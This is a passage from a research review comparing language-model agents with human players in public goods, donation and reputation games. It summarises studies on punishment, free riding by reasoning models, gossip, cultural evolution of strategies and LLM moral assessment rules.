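In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of one model play a 15-round game in which agents chose their own institution. In each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed fines and rewards or one that didn't, then contributed up to 20 tokens to it. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them among its members. Agents in the group with fines and rewards had 20 more tokens to spend on them, and each one either gave another member 1 token or took away 3. The program reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could track another's record from round to round.

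The game copies a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, which is the source of the human figures below. Free riders here are agents who contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Joined the group with sanctions | Fines per reward | Free riders | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
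| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 39.8 |

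The last five rows are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. On average they contributed less than the others, but their behaviour varied considerably. o1-mini usually free rode, and its contributions eventually collapsed, whereas o3-mini at low and medium effort mostly stayed near 10 tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were run only once each, compared with five times for the other models. The claim that reasoning models free ride therefore depends heavily on o1-mini.

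To find out why, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked every agent to justify its decisions and had GPT-4o sort the justifications into 15 categories. Agents in increasingly cooperative groups used cooperative arguments more often than agents in groups that slid into defection, by 63 percentage points. The defecting agents more often cited equilibrium play (by 32 points) or the benefits of free riding (by 28). In the group without sanctions, o1-mini correctly explained that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff. If all seven agents share a group, a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the contributor, so free riding gains 15.4 tokens a round.

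The prompt contained no instruction to maximise earnings, but it did include one to reason deeply about the best strategy when choosing an institution. A model trained on problems with a right answer may treat this as a request for the dominant strategy. The agents' justifications fit that explanation but don't prove it, since a model can write a plausible reason for a choice it made on other grounds.

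All the models preferred rewards to fines, unlike people. A reward gives the recipient what it costs the giver, so it leaves the group's total unchanged, while a fine reduces the total by 4 tokens. The number of fines can therefore be estimated from the earnings. Without fines, GPT-4o's contributions should produce 40 + 0.6 × 13.7, or 48.2 tokens per agent, almost exactly what its agents earned. The same calculation for o3-mini at high effort gives 47.5, but its agents earned 37.0, so they must have imposed about 2.6 fines per agent per round. They earned less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

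### Rerunning the human experiments

Teo's game uses the rules of the 16-city experiment. The study varied the size of the Qwen 2.5 model (six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters), the randomness of its replies (five levels), its numerical precision (two levels), whether it was instruction-tuned, and whether the prompt described the game in neutral, cooperative or competitive terms. This gave 360 settings, each with 24 groups of four. Teo compared the results only with those of the participants in St. Gallen, one of the 16 cities.

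Without punishment, human contributions in St. Gallen fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round on average. The models' contributions fell in only a few settings, all with the 3-billion-parameter model and the competitive description, and never as fast as the human contributions. The largest model contributed its usual amount in the final round at four of the five levels of randomness, even when the prompt announced that the round was the last.

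In a single decision, however, the same model responded to others much as people do. Teo stated what the others would contribute, as in the strategy method, and measured how the reply changed. The 32-billion-parameter model raised its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from the others, similar to the average human slopes of 0.43 in Zurich and 0.67 among Americans. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's slope was only 0.12 to 0.23. Teo concludes that the models can respond to others but don't revise their expectations from round to round. The slope alone can't establish this, because contributions can also settle at a high level when the response curve starts high.

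The table shows the results for instruction-tuned models with the neutral description when Teo added punishment at e = 3. A positive targeting slope means that agents received more punishment when they contributed more. The last column gives the correlation between being punished in one round and punishing others in the next.

| Parameters (billions) | Change in final-round contribution | Targeting slope | Retaliation |
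|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −2.32 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 | −0.51 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

Three of the six models punished contributors more than free riders. If the slope of punishment against contribution counts punishment points, an agent using the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 0.6 tokens by contributing one more token, plus another 1.9 in fines. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. Its slope of −0.25 is within the range of −0.15 to −0.30 that Andrews's estimates imply for three human punishers in most cities.

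The prompts may explain the near-zero correlations more simply than Teo's interpretation that the models don't retaliate. In the appendix, which Teo says contains every prompt word for word, the punishment prompt lists only the current round's contributions, so an agent would have no record of being fined and no reason to retaliate. The printed contribution prompts don't mention fines either, so agents may have noticed punishment only through lower earnings. Punishment would then be a poor deterrent for any player, including a person.

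Wording adds more uncertainty. Teo also called the sanction a "deduction", a "fee" or "points" without changing the payoffs. No label consistently raised or lowered contributions, but agents with 14 billion parameters gave 10.7 tokens in the final round under "punishment" and 5.9 under "points". That gap is twice the effect of adding punishment.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the same game on a wider range of open-weight models. The twelve were Qwen3 in four sizes, Qwen2.5 in two, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B, Phi-3 mini, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the reasoning model R1-Distill 7B. R1-Distill 7B played too few public goods games to count. In round one, eight of the other eleven contributed close to the human average of half the endowment. By round ten, none was close to the human average of 15 percent. Seven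 had increased their contributions, three hadn't changed them, and only Qwen3-32B had reduced them, from 15 percent to nothing. A few lines of code that implement conditional cooperation came closer to the human pattern, with contributions falling from 48 to 7 percent.

Punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by up to 53 percent of the endowment. Contributions fell further in models that punished more. However, in the game without punishment, eight of the eleven models ended up contributing more than three quarters of the endowment, so fines had little room to raise contributions. People start from a much lower level, and even among people punishment made no significant difference in five of the 16 cities. Bin Tareaf points out that the study provides no evidence about frontier models.

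Punishment looks more favourable in newer work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) tested Avalon-M1-Mini at several points during its training on collective rewards. Without punishment, the model contributed 81 percent of the endowment at step 100 and 31 percent at step 150, then partly recovered by step 200. With a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout. In a simulation in *Bias Cascade* (2026), a language model fined low contributors early on, and contributions then stayed higher without further fines, much as they do among people.

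Stronger models may also plan ahead better. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models played 38 games. Their cooperation rates differed by a factor of 48. They defected in the last round of games with a known end, whereas Qwen 2.5 did not.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, dispute the idea that reasoning makes models less cooperative. In their donation game, players alternate between donor and recipient, and no pair meets twice. In one condition, only the recipient learns what the donor did. In the other, the recipient also posts a message about the donor that later donors can read, using one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

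If the game has no final round and everyone refuses to help a player who, according to gossip, has refused to help others, a selfish player should help as long as the discount factor γ is at least c/b, the same condition as before. Without gossip, future donors can't know what a player did earlier, so refusing is always better.

Zhu and colleagues told every agent that it was self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and set γ at 0.99. These are the shares of donors who helped in the game without a final round, over five runs:

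| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| *Chat models* | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| *Reasoning models* | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |

In games with a known final round, where selfish players should always refuse to help, the reasoning models mostly refused even with gossip, while some chat models still helped. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow the incentives. This also fits the behaviour of o1-mini agents, which free rode in a game where free riding gave a higher payoff.

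But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left the agents' goal open, so their results give some evidence of what each model does by default. Because Zhu and colleagues specified a selfish goal, their results mainly show how well each model pursues it. The runs were also short, with each agent acting as a donor only four times, although the agents believed the game had no end.

The messages did more than record who had helped. Cooperation fell sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0 and didn't say which was good. Anastassacos and colleagues' Q-learners also had to agree on what a label meant. Language-model agents have an advantage over Q-learners here because they learn shared meanings for words such as "generous" and "selfish" in training.

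### Strategies passed down through generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, applied the kind of selection used in evolutionary models to language models. Twelve copies of a model each wrote a strategy, then played 12 rounds of a donation game in which the recipient received twice what the donor gave. Donors saw how much the recipient had given in the previous round, how much that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. The six richest agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The process continued for ten generations.

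In five runs per model, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became reliably more cooperative. GPT-4o became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little on average. Claude's success depended on how a run began. In the three runs that succeeded, first-generation agents gave 50 to 54 percent of their resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold like the ones in the reputation models, though five runs are too few to locate it.

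The study measured cooperation by average final resources, which exaggerates differences in generosity because every gift doubles and the recipient can pass it on. If all agents give everything, the average reaches 30,720 units. Under the same rules, it reaches about 13,000 if everyone gives 90 percent and only about 390 if everyone gives half. The share donated is a better measure for comparing models.

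In a second version, donors could also spend resources to remove twice that amount from the recipient (e = 2). Final resources rose for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell substantially for Gemini 1.5 Flash and hardly changed for GPT-4o. Gemini agents punished in 14.3 percent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.7 percent and Claude agents in 0.06 percent. If punishment helped Claude agents, it must have done so almost entirely as a threat. The improvement could also be due to chance, because results varied so much between runs.

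### Turning verdicts into an assessment rule

Language models may affect cooperation without playing, if people ask them whether someone behaved well. Pires and colleagues tested 21 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi, Grok and DeepSeek families on this question. Each model read 43,200 short descriptions of a donor who helped or refused to help a recipient, for example with money or food. Each description gave the recipient's reputation, and the model had to call the donor good or bad.

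The answers produce an assessment rule with four entries, one for each combination of action and recipient. Each entry is the share of 10,800 descriptions in which the model called the donor good. If the model calls 90 percent of donors who refuse to help a bad recipient good, that entry is 0.9 instead of the 0 or 1 in the standard rules. Pires and colleagues then assume that everyone in a simulated population uses the model's rule. With a 1 percent chance of a wrong assessment, observers call such a donor good with probability 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.01, or 0.892. The rest of the simulation is the same as the one used earlier to rank the standard assessment rules.

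Except for Llama 2 7B, all the models generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients but differed on refusing them, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. With shared reputations, rules in that range support 50 to 75 percent cooperation. Some models stood out:

- Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. It produced the most cooperation with shared reputations and almost none with private ones.
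- Claude 3.5 Haiku came close to image scoring. Cooperation was moderate but held up when reputations were private.
- GPT-4o resembled simple standing but sometimes approved of refusing a good recipient. This gave defectors a good name often enough to keep cooperation low.
- Grok 2 followed no recognisable rule towards bad recipients, yet cooperation was high with shared reputations.

Most of these verdicts resemble those of the Japanese participants described earlier, who approved of helping bad recipients and were neutral about refusing them. Nearly all the models judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, and the reason for needing help mattered more. The simulation treats this variation as random. But people who gave the same model the same description would get the same answer. The results for private reputations therefore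 apply better to people who consult different models or describe events differently.

Pires and colleagues also tried to improve the verdicts by telling four models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 7B) that their goal was to maximise cooperation. All four moved towards image scoring. This shift helps cooperation when opinions are private, but when reputations are shared, image scoring supports only about half as much cooperation as stern judging.

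### Can they stand in for people?

Language-model agents are cheap to run and fast, and they can gossip, justify themselves and respond to a norm written in ordinary language. They also match people on some measures of single decisions, such as first contributions, most verdicts on donors and, for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, the response curve. The most thoroughly tested models did much worse over repeated rounds, when contributions should decline and fines should change behaviour. This limits their use for studying punishment and reciprocity, because a modeller needs to get those processes right.

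Even a close match with human behaviour may only reflect memorisation, because the models' training text probably includes the classic experiments. Bin Tareaf checked for this by changing the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always gave the higher payoff. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds, then defected in 32 percent of final rounds. People often defect at the end of the usual game, but in this version defecting had no benefit.

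Copies of one model also vary less than people do. Making replies more random spreads choices around a single typical answer, whereas human groups include free riders, exact matchers and other types. When Teo pooled agents with different settings, the relative spread of choices rose from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. However, a similar spread doesn't guarantee a similar mix of types.

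Changes in presentation that leave the game itself the same can also affect cooperation. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and by 40 for Llama 3.1 8B, and an earlier section described a similar effect of layout on GPT-5.2. Bin Tareaf found a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons where just the presentation changed, but a modeller can't tell in advance which combinations of model and game will be affected.

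Liu and colleagues propose a more modest use, screening explanations before testing them on people. Their own results show why the tests on people are necessary. In one simulation of how cooperation spreads from person to person, some added rules changed contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did, so contagion couldn't have caused the change.

Whether models behave like people matters less to researchers who, like Vallinder and Hughes, want to know how AI agents will treat each other. Their difficulty is that models change quickly. Most of the results above describe models from 2024 and 2025, and Avalon-M1-Mini's contributions fell by 50 percentage points within 50 steps of training.
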